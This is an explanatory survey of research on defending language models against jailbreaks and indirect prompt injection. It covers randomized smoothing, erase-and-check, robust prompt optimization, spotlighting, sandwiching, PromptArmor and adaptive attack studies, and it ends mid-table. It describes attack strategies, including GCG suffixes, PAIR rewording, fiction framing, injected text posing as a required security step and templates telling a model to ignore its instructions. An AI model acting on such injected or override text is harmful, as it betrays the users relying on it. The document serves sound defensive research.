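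*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this assumption rarely holds in practice. For GCG and for PAIR, which produces natural-sounding text, the attack success rate fell gradually as more characters changed, rather than dropping suddenly to zero. The paper instead assumes that an attack with at least $k$ altered characters fails with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. If 80% of copies have at least $k$ altered characters and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, $p$ could be as low as 0.64, and the guarantee for ten copies falls from 99.4% to 89%. The developer has to estimate $\varepsilon$ from known attacks, so the guarantee covers a new attack only if it is at least as fragile as those attacks.

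The idea comes from image classification, where randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. This can guarantee that small enough changes to the image won't alter the result. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that the theory doesn't apply directly to language, because adding a tiny amount of numerical noise to a token has no clear meaning.

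Kumar and colleagues compared erase-and-check with their own smoothing version, which blocks an input only if the filter flags a majority of the shortened texts. At best, the smoothing version can certify suffixes up to half the maximum erase length, or 10 tokens instead of 20. Erase-and-check can certify longer suffixes because it blocks an input if the filter flags even one text, but this also makes it more prone to false alarms.

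Researchers have since tried other kinds of smoothing. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces random character changes with rewrites that keep the meaning. It reports a better balance between safety and usefulness than other defences in tests on three models and three attacks. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) reports success against both established and adaptive attacks. These experimental results are encouraging, but they cover only the attacks that researchers tried, and they don't extend a guarantee to attacks that break the guarantee's assumptions.

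### When a guarantee is impossible

Some limits on these guarantees apply to any attack. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) studies systems that answer only when a confidence score is above a cut-off. Conformal risk control uses scored examples to choose the cut-off so that the average loss on the answers stays below a limit $\alpha$.

If the model's average loss without any refusals, $\mu$, is already below $\alpha$, it may not need to refuse anything. If $\mu$ is higher, some refusals are unavoidable. Suppose the system answers a share $q$ of inputs. Its average loss on those is at most $\alpha$, and the loss on the rest would have been at most 1, so $\mu\le\alpha q+(1-q)$. Rearranging gives

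$$1-q\;\ge\;\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

For example, if 60% of a set of attacks draw a harmful response and the developer wants at most 10% harmful responses among those allowed, the system has to refuse at least 56% of the attacks. A larger validation set or a better confidence score can't reduce this minimum. For a chatbot that may not be a problem, because refusing an attack is usually the right response. But the system relies on the confidence score to pick out the right inputs to refuse. If the score ranks harmful and harmless responses no better than chance, the only safe choice is to refuse everything.

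Kotte's other impossibility result covers systems whose inputs may change over time in any way and that learn their loss only on the inputs they answer. No procedure can guarantee that the risk of such a system's answers stays below $\alpha$ at all times, unless the system never answers. Roughly, this is because the system can find out how risky its answers are only by giving them, which is itself risky.

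The guarantee becomes possible again if the system also learns what the loss would have been on the inputs it refused. This is easy for toxicity, because a classifier can score a draft response that the chatbot never sends. It is much harder if people have to judge the responses.

Kotte tested these ideas on information extraction, question answering and classification, not on toxicity or attacks. In 16 tests, the cut-off came from one dataset and the questions from another, and the average loss without refusals was at least 0.40, with a limit of 0.10. A fixed cut-off broke the limit in 14 of them, and so did an adaptive method that adjusted the cut-off after each answer. A monitor that saw the loss on every input never broke it. (As printed, the adaptive rule lowers the cut-off after a bad answer, which would make the system answer more often. If the experiments used the rule in that form,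 its failures are weak evidence against adaptive methods in general.)

### Which guarantees could help in choosing a system prompt

Kotte's minimum refusal rate depends on the system prompt through $\mu$. A prompt that reduced harmful responses to those attacks from 60% to 30% would lower the minimum from 56% to 22%. But the developer has to measure that reduction on those attacks.

SmoothLLM's guarantee comes from randomly changing the input, so it is no reason to prefer one system prompt to another. A developer could still use SmoothLLM with a prompt chosen for low toxicity, but she would have to score the validation queries again with smoothing on, because the random changes could affect how toxic the model's answers are.

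The random prefixes apply more directly to prompt selection. Chaudhary and colleagues compared models, but a developer could use the same method to compare system prompts, measuring toxicity instead of bias. She could add a random prefix to each of 3,500 queries and run all 20 candidate prompts on them. As with ordinary traffic, a prompt would pass if no more than 219 of its responses scored above 0.05. Fifty prefixed queries would be too few, because even a prompt with no toxic responses could be certified only to keep the toxic response rate below about 11%, after correcting for testing 20 candidates.

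Erase-and-check doesn't depend on the chatbot's system prompt, but when Llama 2 is the filter, it does depend on the filter's prompt. That prompt includes an instruction to answer "not harmful" if a request is unclear or incomplete, which presumably reduces false alarms on shortened texts. A developer could choose the filter's prompt with the certified search that Jawad and colleagues used for guardrails. If she certified that the filter misses at most 10% of plain harmful requests, erase-and-check would extend the same limit to those requests with any suffix of up to 20 tokens. She would need to measure the benign pass rate on the complete procedure, because a filter that rarely blocks a harmless request in one check may block it much more often over 21 checks.

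## Robust Prompt Optimization: a defensive prompt trained against jailbreaks

Erase-and-check can give a guarantee that covers every suffix because it limits how much text the attacker may add and where. A developer who gives up the guarantee can drop those limits and instead run an attacker during the search for a prompt, tuning the prompt until the attacker fails. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024) did this in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*. They tuned a short defensive text, which they placed after the user's input as part of the system prompt. Of the cases considered here, their method (RPO) is the closest to choosing a system prompt for its worst-case behaviour, where the worst case is the most successful attack the program can find rather than the most toxic few per cent of ordinary responses.

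### Alternating attack and defence

RPO uses two losses. For a harmful request $x$, an attack $A$ that disguises it and a defensive text $p$, they are

$$L_{\text{adv}}(A,p)=-\ln\Pr[\text{harmful answer}\mid A(x),p],\qquad L_{\text{safe}}(A,p)=-\ln\Pr[\text{refusal}\mid A(x),p].$$

The attacker wants the first to be low and the developer wants the second to be low. Slightly simplified, the objective is

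$$\min_p\;L_{\text{safe}}(A^*,p),\qquad\text{where } A^*=\arg\min_{A}L_{\text{adv}}(A,p).$$

Zhou and colleagues call this a minimax objective, because the developer minimises the damage from whichever attack does the most. (Both steps are minimisations on paper only because each side has its own loss.)

For example, suppose three attacks draw a harmful answer 2%, 10% and 30% of the time. The program adjusts the defensive text against the third attack. If that lowers the third attack's success rate to 5%, the second attack becomes the strongest, so the program adjusts the text against that one next.

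These losses measure refusal, not abusive language, so they suit jailbreaks better than a toxicity score does.

Zhou and colleagues tuned a 20-token defensive text on Llama-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023, with 25 harmful requests from AdvBench. They used three kinds of attack: GCG, hand-written jailbreaks from a public website, and PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewording a request until another answers it. Every 50 steps, or about ten times over the 500-step run, the program wrote new GCG and PAIR attacks against the current defensive text and picked the strongest attack for each request. The hand-written jailbreaks stayed the same. Between these rounds, the program used gradients to find promising replacements for single tokens, tried 64 altered texts at each step and kept the one that made refusals most likely.

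They also tried to prove that the benefit carries over to unseen requests and attackers. Their bound takes the improvement on the $n$ tuning requests, subtracts the Hoeffding margin, and adds $nq$, where $q$ is the probability that the new attacker is stronger than the one in tuning. The plus sign must be a mistake, because it makes the bound better as attackers get stronger, and they explain that it should get worse. With 25 requests and $q=10\%$, the bound would imply a drop in attack success of more than 200 percentage points. If they meant to subtract the term, the bound is positive only when $q$ is below about 3%. The Hoeffding margin also assumes requests that weren't used for tuning, but the program had tuned the text on these 25. Jawad and colleagues designed CRISP to avoid this kind of reuse.

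### The results in 2024

The first tests used JailbreakBench, a collection of 100 harmful requests, and the same three kinds of attack as the tuning. With RPO, PAIR's success rate fell from 50% to 6% against GPT-4, from 82% to 16% against Vicuna-13B, an open model with little safety training, and from 4% to 0% against Llama-2-7B. GCG's success rate fell to 0% on all six models tested. The defensive text worked on other models even though it was tuned only on Llama-2.

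Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 63 jailbreak defences, argue that researchers should judge a defence by how much it adds to the model's own safety training. By that standard, the 0% attack success rate on Llama-2 is a small improvement, since the model already resisted 96% of the PAIR attacks without the defensive prompt.

RPO was weak against hand-written jailbreaks, even though they were part of the tuning. They succeeded against Vicuna 79% of the time without RPO and 70% with it. Llama-2 already refused all of them without any defence, so they probably had almost no effect on the tuning.

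Zhou and colleagues then tested RPO on HarmBench, a collection of 400 harmful requests, using six attacks. Two of these, GCG and PAIR, had been used to tune RPO. The four unseen attacks included TAP, which explores a branching tree of rewordings, and AutoDAN, which generates readable jailbreaks automatically. The table shows the average of their figures for each group, without and then with RPO.

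| Model | GCG and PAIR | Four attacks not used in tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 58% → 25% | 43% → 32% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21% → 6% | 4% → 2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 39% → 19% | 21% → 18% |
| GPT-4 | 28% → 20% | 15% → 13% |

RPO made the new attacks less successful on every model, which supports the claim that its protection transfers, but it reduced the success of familiar attacks much more. On GPT-4, it cut the success rate by about a quarter for GCG and PAIR and by less than a tenth for the other four attacks.

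RPO could be much less effective against a familiar attack when the requests were new. On GPT-4, it cut PAIR's success rate from 50% to 6% on JailbreakBench but only from 34% to 31% on HarmBench, which includes categories, such as copyright infringement, that the tuning requests did not cover. A developer who tested only on JailbreakBench would have badly overestimated the defence.

Zhou and colleagues also let the attacker optimise against the defended model. PAIR's success rate against Vicuna rose from 16% to 20%, and GCG's from 0% to 1%. Neither attack ever succeeded against Llama-2. The researchers reported that 500 steps of GCG generally could not break the defence, but warned that its protection may weaken against an attacker stronger than the one used in tuning, and that it doesn't usually make a model fully robust.

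The defence reduced performance in ordinary use only slightly. Scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge, barely changed. On MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of 10, Vicuna's score fell from 6.57 to 5.96 and GPT-4's from 9.32 to 9.20. Sometimes the model mentioned the defensive text in its answer, mostly when the user's query was short. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggested adding the text only to longer queries, but this would leave the model without the defence against short attacks.

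### Self-reminders and Prompt Adversarial Tuning

Self-reminders are a simpler defence from 2023, in which the developer wraps the user's query in instructions to answer safely. They need no tuning, so every attack is unseen. In *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared them with their own method on five attacks. Self-reminders cut the average attack success rate from 32.6% to 1.4% on Llama-2-7B but left it at 70.8% on Vicuna-7B. The researchers had less reason to get the best out of self-reminders than out of their own method.

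Their own method, Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT), also alternates between attack and defence, but only against GCG-style suffixes. It produces a 15-token prefix, which the developer puts before the user's query. Unlike RPO, PAT includes harmless questions in the objective. The program minimises

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{benign}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{safe}},$$

where $L_{\text{benign}}$ is low when the model gives the expected answers to ordinary search questions. A smaller $\alpha$ made the model more robust and less useful.

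Mo and colleagues first tested PAT against attackers who did not know about it, and then against attackers who had access to both the model's parameters and the defence. These are the results for Vicuna-7B.

| Attack | No defence | PAT, attacker unaware | PAT, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 92% | 1% | 23% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 5% | 37% |
| PAIR | 79% | 1% | 21% |
| TAP | 55% | 2% | 18% |

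The second column of results shows excellent transfer, since PAT was tuned against only the first of these attacks. But all four attacks succeeded far more often once the attacker took the defence into account, and AutoDAN recovered about half of its original success rate. Mo and colleagues describe the adaptive results as reliable robustness because every rate is still well below the undefended one. They also consider robustness against a fully informed attacker an ideal, not a practical goal, because developers can keep the defence hidden.

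The adaptive figures probably understate how often attacks can succeed against PAT, because Mo and colleagues used existing attack programs. An attack designed specifically to break PAT might work better.

### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

Nasr and colleagues set out to break RPO and eleven other defences in October 2025. Three of the twelve, including RPO, change the prompt, three retrain the model, four filter inputs or outputs, and two depend on keeping a secret from the attacker. Most target prompt injections, but RPO and one of the retraining methods, Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks.

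The study had four kinds of attacker:

- a gradient method, based on GCG, which needs access to the model's internals
- reinforcement learning, in which a language model proposes attacks and learns from the scores they get
- an evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts
- people, who competed in an online contest.

Nasr and colleagues tested each defence only with the attackers they thought most likely to succeed, and generally followed the defence's original evaluation. They caution that the resulting success rates aren't comparable between defences.

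The attackers had large budgets by design. For each harmful request, the reinforcement-learning attacker ran 32 sessions of five attempts, or 160 attempts. It had access to the defended model's answers and the method section of the paper that introduced the defence. Standard GCG scores 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 candidates for one suffix.

On HarmBench, the reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded against RPO 98% of the time, and the gradient attacker succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement-learning attacker also succeeded against Circuit Breakers every time. Across the twelve defences, most success rates were above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

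Automatic graders can inflate results like these, because an attacker that learns from a score may learn to fool the grader instead of the model. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

The gradient result is puzzling because Zhou and colleagues had also used GCG against the defended model and had almost never succeeded. They used JailbreakBench, whereas Nasr and colleagues used HarmBench, and the base models may have differed too. But a change of benchmark alone seems unlikely to explain a rise in attack success from about 1% to 96%. Nasr and colleagues emphasise that they tuned and scaled their attacks carefully, and GCG is sensitive to its settings. If that explains the difference, a defence's designers can choose the right kind of adaptive attack but run it badly, so their failure to break the defence is weak evidence that others will fail.

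The reinforcement-learning result doesn't depend on any of this. Its attacker needed no gradients, and one of the successful texts looked like an ordinary request for help with a work of fiction.

### Why the tuning did not carry over

Nasr and colleagues conclude that a carefully tuned prompt can block a fixed set of attacks but does not generalise beyond them. They saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked on models with prompt defences and on models without them. RPO therefore seems to have blocked particular texts and their close variants, since blocking whole strategies would have forced attackers to switch to others.

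Defences that retrain a language model can be compared with adversarial training in image classification, and the comparison is useful for prompts too. Researchers first trained image classifiers on altered images prepared in advance. The classifiers resisted those images but quickly failed against new altered ones. Training worked better when a program searched at each step for the alteration to each image that did the most damage against the current classifier. Even then, the classifier became robust only to the kind of alteration the program had searched for.

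RPO falls between these two approaches. It generated new GCG and PAIR attacks during tuning, so its attacks weren't entirely fixed. But it did so only about ten times, for 25 requests, and it adjusted just 20 tokens, whereas adversarial training adjusts all of a classifier's parameters.

Attackers also have many more options with language than with images. In image classification, researchers usually study alterations too small for people to notice, so a program can search that limited space thoroughly. Zhou and colleagues defined their attacker as someone who may rewrite the input in any way that fits the model's length limit. Three kinds of attack cover very little of that space, and a stronger version of GCG would not have exposed the program to fictional framings.

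RPO therefore probably needs to be tuned on a much wider range of attacks, as Zhou and colleagues suggest for future work. It is unclear whether any 20-token text could withstand them all. The same doubt applies to choosing from a list of 20 or 50 system prompts, because even the best one may be easy to break.

### How much protection is left?

A defence that fails against a determined attacker may still stop most other attackers. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful for blocking some unsophisticated attacks, and the same is probably true of defensive prompts.

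Suppose that 950 of 1,000 attackers copy a jailbreak from a website and the other 50 adapt to the defence. The copied jailbreak works 80% of the time without a defensive prompt and 1% of the time with one, while the adaptive attackers succeed 98% of the time either way. The prompt then reduces the number of successful attackers from 809 to about 59, of whom 49 are adaptive. A developer who wants to keep a chatbot from embarrassing her company might be very pleased with this reduction, but it would be little comfort if a single success could cause serious harm.

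Real attackers may also have fewer resources than the ones in the study. A user of a commercial chatbot can't compute gradients through it, and the provider may suspend an account that sends dozens of harmful requests. Few people have a language model without safety training and the means to keep training it. Nasr and colleagues deliberately tested whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if it can be broken with a day of computing on a GPU cluster. A success rate of 98% therefore doesn't measure how much RPO slowed the attackers down.

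The budget argument has limits, though. An attacker can send 160 attempts by hand in an afternoon, and automated attempts can cost very little, as they did in Best-of-N jailbreaking. Once a successful attack is public, anyone can use it. Mo and colleagues cite a hand-written jailbreak that stayed online for more than 240 days while still working on popular models. The effort of finding an attack matters less if thousands of people can reuse it, at least until the developer notices and blocks it.

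### A hundred system prompts on one model

More recent work better shows how much a system prompt can do against attacks that don't adapt. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) tested Google's gemma-3-4b-it with 100 system prompts written by another model, using 2,622 prompts from a jailbreak collection. With one attempt per jailbreak prompt, the attack success rate ranged from 22.1% to 79.6% across the system prompts.

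With that many attacks, sampling error for each system prompt is only about one percentage point, so chance can't explain the differences between prompts. A developer could certify, with 95% confidence, that new attacks from the same source would succeed against the best prompt at most about 25% of the time. This bound comes from the Clopper–Pearson formula, with a Bonferroni correction for the 100 candidates.

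The figures may exaggerate the difference in safety. The study's main grader counts a response as a successful attack if it is at least ten characters long and contains none of 30 common refusal phrases. Irrelevant or harmless answers can therefore count as successes, and some of the 2,622 prompts weren't harmful. A system prompt that made the model refuse nearly everything would also score very well.

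Helm and colleagues found this problem in a related defence, which shows the model an example of a refused attack before each query. In tests on several models, compliance with harmless prompts fell from 73% to 41%. On attacks not used in the tuning, safety rose by about as much as helpfulness fell.

They also compared 79 models by the meaning of their answers to a set of prompts, and predicted each model's attack success rate from the five models with the most similar answers. Answers to non-harmful prompts predicted attack success on harmful prompts about as well as answers to prompts from a typical harmful category did. So a model's behaviour on harmless queries carries some information about its vulnerability to jailbreaks. But a developer needs attack results for similar models to use this information, and a toxicity score reduces each answer to a single number that may not preserve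 it.

All 100 system prompts faced the same static attacks, so the comparison doesn't show how well the prompt that scored 22.1% would protect the model against an adaptive attacker.

### A defence that makes no claim against informed attackers

Some designers now limit their claims accordingly. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) presents a learned rule that inserts punctuation at chosen points in the user's text before the model reads it. A genetic program evolved the rule over 105 generations, keeping versions that made jailbreaks fail. Like SmoothLLM, AlcaTRAz relies on small changes to the text making jailbreaks fail, but it makes one fixed change instead of many random ones.

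Reš and colleagues tested AlcaTRAz on 33 open models with 22 kinds of attack. A judge model scored each response from 0, for no help with the harmful request, to 10, for full compliance. The most common score fell from 10 to 2, while the average score for answers to harmless questions fell only from 8.62 to 8.35. In 73.4% of the combinations of model and attack, it had the best combined score for safety and usefulness of the four defences compared. One of the other three was a system prompt that tells the model to put safety before helpfulness.

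The most common score reveals nothing about the tail, and Reš and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks still drew highly harmful answers.

Reš and colleagues distinguish three attackers: one who doesn't know about the defence, one who knows that some defence is present, and one who knows the exact rule. Their experiments cover only the first, and they claim no robustness against the third. Since the rule always changes a given text in the same way, the third attacker could work out exactly what the model will read and adjust the attack to survive the punctuation. They therefore recommend AlcaTRAz as one layer among several.

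## Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching: instructions against injected text

RPO, PAT and AlcaTRAz defend a model against its own user. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is honest and the hostile text is in the data the model reads. Refusing is often the right response to a jailbreak, but He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that an assistant facing an injection still has a legitimate task to finish. They therefore measure how often the attack succeeds, and how often the assistant completes the user's task with and without an attack.

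Prompt injections usually cause harm through an action, such as sending money or deleting a file, so a developer who chooses a system prompt for low toxicity has no particular reason to include anything about injected text. Researchers designed spotlighting and prompt sandwiching as prompt-based defences against prompt injection. If they fail, a prompt chosen for low toxicity is unlikely to do better.

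### Two defences and a test environment

Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust. Nasr and colleagues describe a version that puts delimiters around the trusted text and tells the model to pay extra attention to it. Other versions mark the untrusted text instead. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so the model doesn't lose track of it. In the earlier lasagne example, the assistant would read the request for a summary, then the recipe page with its hidden instruction about turnips, then the request again.

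Researchers often test such defences in AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks in a simulated office. It has 97 user tasks: 40 involve ordinary office work such as email and calendars, 21 the messaging service Slack, 20 travel, and 16 banking (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *PromptArmor*). The benchmark pairs these tasks with attackers' goals, such as stealing private data, and plants the attacker's text in data that the tools return. A program then checks what the model did, which is more reliable than asking another model to judge a piece of writing.

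AgentDojo includes a few static attacks. Each is a template that puts the same wording around any attacker's goal. For example, one imitates an important message, and another tells the model to ignore its previous instructions.

### Static templates and adaptive search

Nasr and colleagues took 80 combinations of user task and attacker's goal from AgentDojo, leaving out the banking tasks because they considered them less realistic. For each combination, one language model wrote eight attack texts at a time. The program planted each text and ran the assistant, and a second model scored the attempt from 1 to 10. The first model then received a selection of earlier attempts with their scores and wrote new ones. The search could make up to 800 attempts.

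In the table, each cell gives the success rate of a static template, followed by that of the search.

| Model | No prompt defence | Spotlighting | Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 21% / 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 25% / 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 5% / 96% | 1% / 99% | 4% / 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% / 75% | 0% / 47% | 0% / 69% |

Nasr and colleagues summarise these results as a success rate as low as 1% for static attacks and above 95% for adaptive ones. The 1% comes from using spotlighting on Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 that its developers had already trained to ignore injected instructions. Training alone cut the static rate from 35% to 5%, while spotlighting alone cut it only to 28%. Most of the protection in the 1% figure therefore came from training, and neither defence made much difference under the adaptive search.

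It was unclear how much RPO slowed its attackers, but there is better evidence on spotlighting and prompt sandwiching. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of attempts before the first success was 13 with no defence and 14 with either defence. On Meta-SecAlign, it was 37 in all three cases.

GPT-5 Mini is an exception. It resisted every static attack without any prompt defence, so those attacks can't show whether spotlighting or sandwiching helps it. Under the search, spotlighting reduced the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. This doesn't fit very well with Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that prompt defences add no robustness to an undefended model. A difference of 28 percentage points over 80 cases is probably too large to be luck, though the search ran only once per case and its results vary a lot between runs. They expect that more parallel searches would achieve a high success rate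 against GPT-5 Mini too. Even so, spotlighting may give some models modest protection against an attacker with a limited budget.

The defences did little harm to performance in ordinary use, except that spotlighting reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Llama 3.3 completed from 57% to 39%.

One successful attack helps explain why sandwiching fails. The injected text presented the attacker's goal as a security step that the model had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't help, because the model can follow the injected text without abandoning that request. The repetition might even make the false step seem more urgent.

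### The human attack contest

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text for an AgentDojo tool to return, then watched the assistant's reasoning and actions as it read the text. Shorter successful texts earned more points, which encouraged people to keep refining attacks that already worked. The organisers hid the models' names and didn't say which challenges had a defence.

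The participants produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching. People can therefore beat both defences, but the counts don't measure how much protection the defences gave, because they depend on how many people tried and how often.

Each defended challenge had an undefended twin with the same task, which allows a better comparison. With spotlighting, a larger share of submissions succeeded than in the undefended twin for four of the six model settings. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the share rose from 28.8% to 43.7%. On Grok 4, it fell from 10.9% to 2.7%. With sandwiching, the share rose for three settings, fell for two and stayed the same for one.

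Spotlighting probably did not make Gemini easier to attack. Participants may have reused texts that had worked in the undefended version of the challenge, and some may have sent the same text many times. The contest also tested each defence on only one user task and one attacker goal. The safest reading is that the contest shows no consistent benefit from either defence, and large differences between models. In each of these challenges, less than 1% of submissions against GPT-5 Mini succeeded.

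The automated search and the human contest had 29 scenarios in common, which covered all the defences tested on AgentDojo and several models. The search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 attempts, while at least one participant succeeded in every scenario. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try each scenario but the search was run on it only once. Nasr and colleagues also compared the search with the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. A developer who runs only an automated search may therefore miss attacks that a skilled person would find.

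### A smaller gap on smaller models

He et al. tested seven defences, including spotlighting and sandwiching, on two small open models. For each defence, they recorded the success rates of the best static attack and the best of six adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate across the defences was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 points.

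Part of the rise may come from the choice of cases. He and colleagues measured the static rates on 420 cases, but because adaptive attacks were expensive to run, they tested those on only 40, chosen from cases where the model was vulnerable. A static attack would probably also succeed more often on those 40. The averages also mix prompt defences with filters and training, so they don't isolate the effect of a prompt.

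The adaptive rates are also much lower than most of those in the 2025 study, although one of the six attacks was a version of the same search with the same default settings. A small model may fail at an attacker's task, as it does at a user's, because it can't manage the steps, so its low attack success rate may partly reflect its limited abilities.

He et al. argue that existing defences fail because they check whether a text looks like an injection, not whether the assistant's next action follows from the user's request. An attacker can keep the same goal and change the wording until the text no longer looks suspicious. Their search for attacks against prompt defences found a text that presented the attacker's goal as urgent data the assistant had to process as part of its work. The delimiters correctly marked the text as data, but the model still acted on it.

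### A hardened system prompt on its own

*Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) tests the system prompt more cleanly, because it changes only the prompt and keeps the models, formulas and attacks the same. In the experiment, a reliable program called a solver determines whether a logical formula can be true, and a language model reports the answer to the user. The attacker adds a note beside the answer, or a comment inside the formula, to make the model report the opposite. The harm is a false report, so the experiment tests the same weakness as AgentDojo without any tools.

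The hardened prompt marks the formula and notes as untrusted, says that the solver's answer has priority, and tells the model to ignore any instructions in the untrusted text. Huang and Deng tested it on five open models with four static attack templates.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.91 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.54 | 0.24 |
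| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.61 | 0.14 |

This is a much larger benefit than spotlighting or sandwiching gave against AgentDojo's static attacks, and only the system prompt can explain it. The benefit varies by model, so testing on just one can mislead a developer. The hardened prompt almost solved the problem on Qwen-2.5, but on gpt-oss the attacks still succeeded about a quarter of the time.

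Huang and Deng then wrote two templates to counter the hardened prompt. The first, which says that the warning about untrusted text doesn't apply to this item, succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 64% under the ordinary prompt. The hardened prompt thus cut this attack's success by only a third, compared with about three quarters for static attacks. The second template, which claims the authority to override the system prompt, succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 18% for the best static template. With 120 trials for each, that difference could easily be chance.

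These attacks were only weakly adaptive. The researchers wrote each template once, with the defence in mind, and didn't revise it after seeing the results. If a single sentence written in advance raised the success rate from 14% to 43%, a search with hundreds of attempts would probably raise it further.

About half of the static attacks that still worked under the hardened prompt left the solver's answer intact in the model's report and reversed only the conclusion drawn from it. A program that only checked whether the model repeated the solver's answer correctly would miss all of these attacks. Huang and Deng's solution is to have ordinary software print the conclusion directly from the solver's answer. The attack then fails every time, because the model no longer writes the conclusion.

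Similarly, in a "plan-then-execute" design such as CaMeL, the assistant decides which tools to use before it reads any untrusted data, so injected text can't add a new step. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their tests because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had selected. But such an assistant can't do tasks where the next step depends on what it reads, like checking a product's rating and buying a replacement if the rating is low. Both methods can rule out certain attacks regardless of wording, which no system prompt in these experiments did.

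### Choosing delimiters by their test scores

Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, used a method similar to selecting a prompt by its score on a sample. They generated many pairs of delimiters to put around the user's input, scored each pair by how often known attacks succeeded against it, and kept the best 84. The assistant picks one of these pairs at random for each request, so an attacker can't simply write the closing delimiter and continue outside the delimited input.

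If there are $n$ pairs, and attacks succeed with average probability $\bar P$ after a wrong guess, then an attacker who knows the whole list succeeds with probability

$$\frac{1}{n}+\frac{n-1}{n}\,\bar P.$$

With 100 pairs and $\bar P=5\%$, that is about 6%. On 1,200 attacks the researchers had collected, the success rate ranged from 1.8% to 8.2% across models.

The formula describes a single attempt, and an attacker who keeps trying is increasingly likely to guess the right pair of delimiters. The attacker may not need to guess, because text that poses as a necessary step in the user's task can work from inside the delimiters. The average $\bar P$ comes from known attacks and could be much higher for a new one. Wang and colleagues also chose the delimiters using variants of 20 of the strongest attacks in the same collection, so the test has the overfitting problem that led Jawad and colleagues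 to keep a separate certification set.

### PromptArmor

In PromptArmor, Shi and colleagues give the defensive instructions to a separate model. This model, an ordinary language model, is prompted to read each tool result, decide whether it contains an injection, and copy out the injected part. A program then deletes that part, and the assistant continues with the rest. PromptArmor is a guardrail, like the one Jawad and colleagues certified, but it cleans the text instead of blocking it.

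Shi and colleagues tested the PromptArmor guardrail against AgentDojo's four static templates, with GPT-4.1 as the assistant. They counted a case as a successful attack if any of the four templates worked. The success rate was 54.5% with no defence, 51.5% with delimiters, 29.9% with a repeated prompt, and zero with PromptArmor running on GPT-4.1. PromptArmor wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of clean tool results.

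The wording of the guardrail's prompt had a large effect on GPT-3.5, an older model. GPT-3.5 couldn't interpret the term "prompt injection", and attacks succeeded 34.5% of the time. When Shi and colleagues added a definition to the prompt, the rate fell to 6.8%, but the share of clean results wrongly flagged rose from 0.06% to 11.2%. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did equally well with different prompts. As with the toxicity experiment on Flan-T5, a large effect of wording on an old model may not carry over to newer ones.

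For an adaptive test, Shi and colleagues used AgentVigil, a program that mutates attack templates and keeps the ones that succeed most often. They ran it against assistants protected by PromptArmor, and the five best templates succeeded only 0.34% of the time. Spotlighting and sandwiching did far worse with the same assistant, even against static attacks.

The attack was probably weak, however. Without any defence, the five templates succeeded only 37% of the time, whereas five templates that AgentVigil had developed against unprotected assistants succeeded 70% of the time, so the adaptation had produced worse attacks. One explanation is that a text mild enough to get past PromptArmor is also less likely to persuade the assistant, which would be a benefit of PromptArmor. Another is that the program had almost no information for improving the templates, because it relies on their success rates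 and nearly all of them failed. Nasr and colleagues argue that a score recording only success or failure reduces a search to random guessing, so their own search uses detailed feedback and a score from 1 to 10.

AgentVigil's templates also have to work across many tasks, while the stronger search produces a separate text for each task and can revise it up to 800 times. That search succeeded at least 90% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro behind each of three other guardrails (Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor). At least two of these are small trained classifiers, and PromptArmor's larger model may be harder to evade. Still, the 0.34% result is weak evidence about an attacker who concentrates on one task, though it is good evidence that PromptArmor stops general-purpose templates.

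### What training adds to the prompt

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reran the search attack from the 2025 study on AgentDojo, again with 80 cases and up to 800 attempts each. All three versions of the model used prompt sandwiching, so the differences between them come from training.

| Version of Qwen3.6-27B, all with sandwiching | Static attack | Search, 800 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No defensive training | 26.9% | 81.3% |
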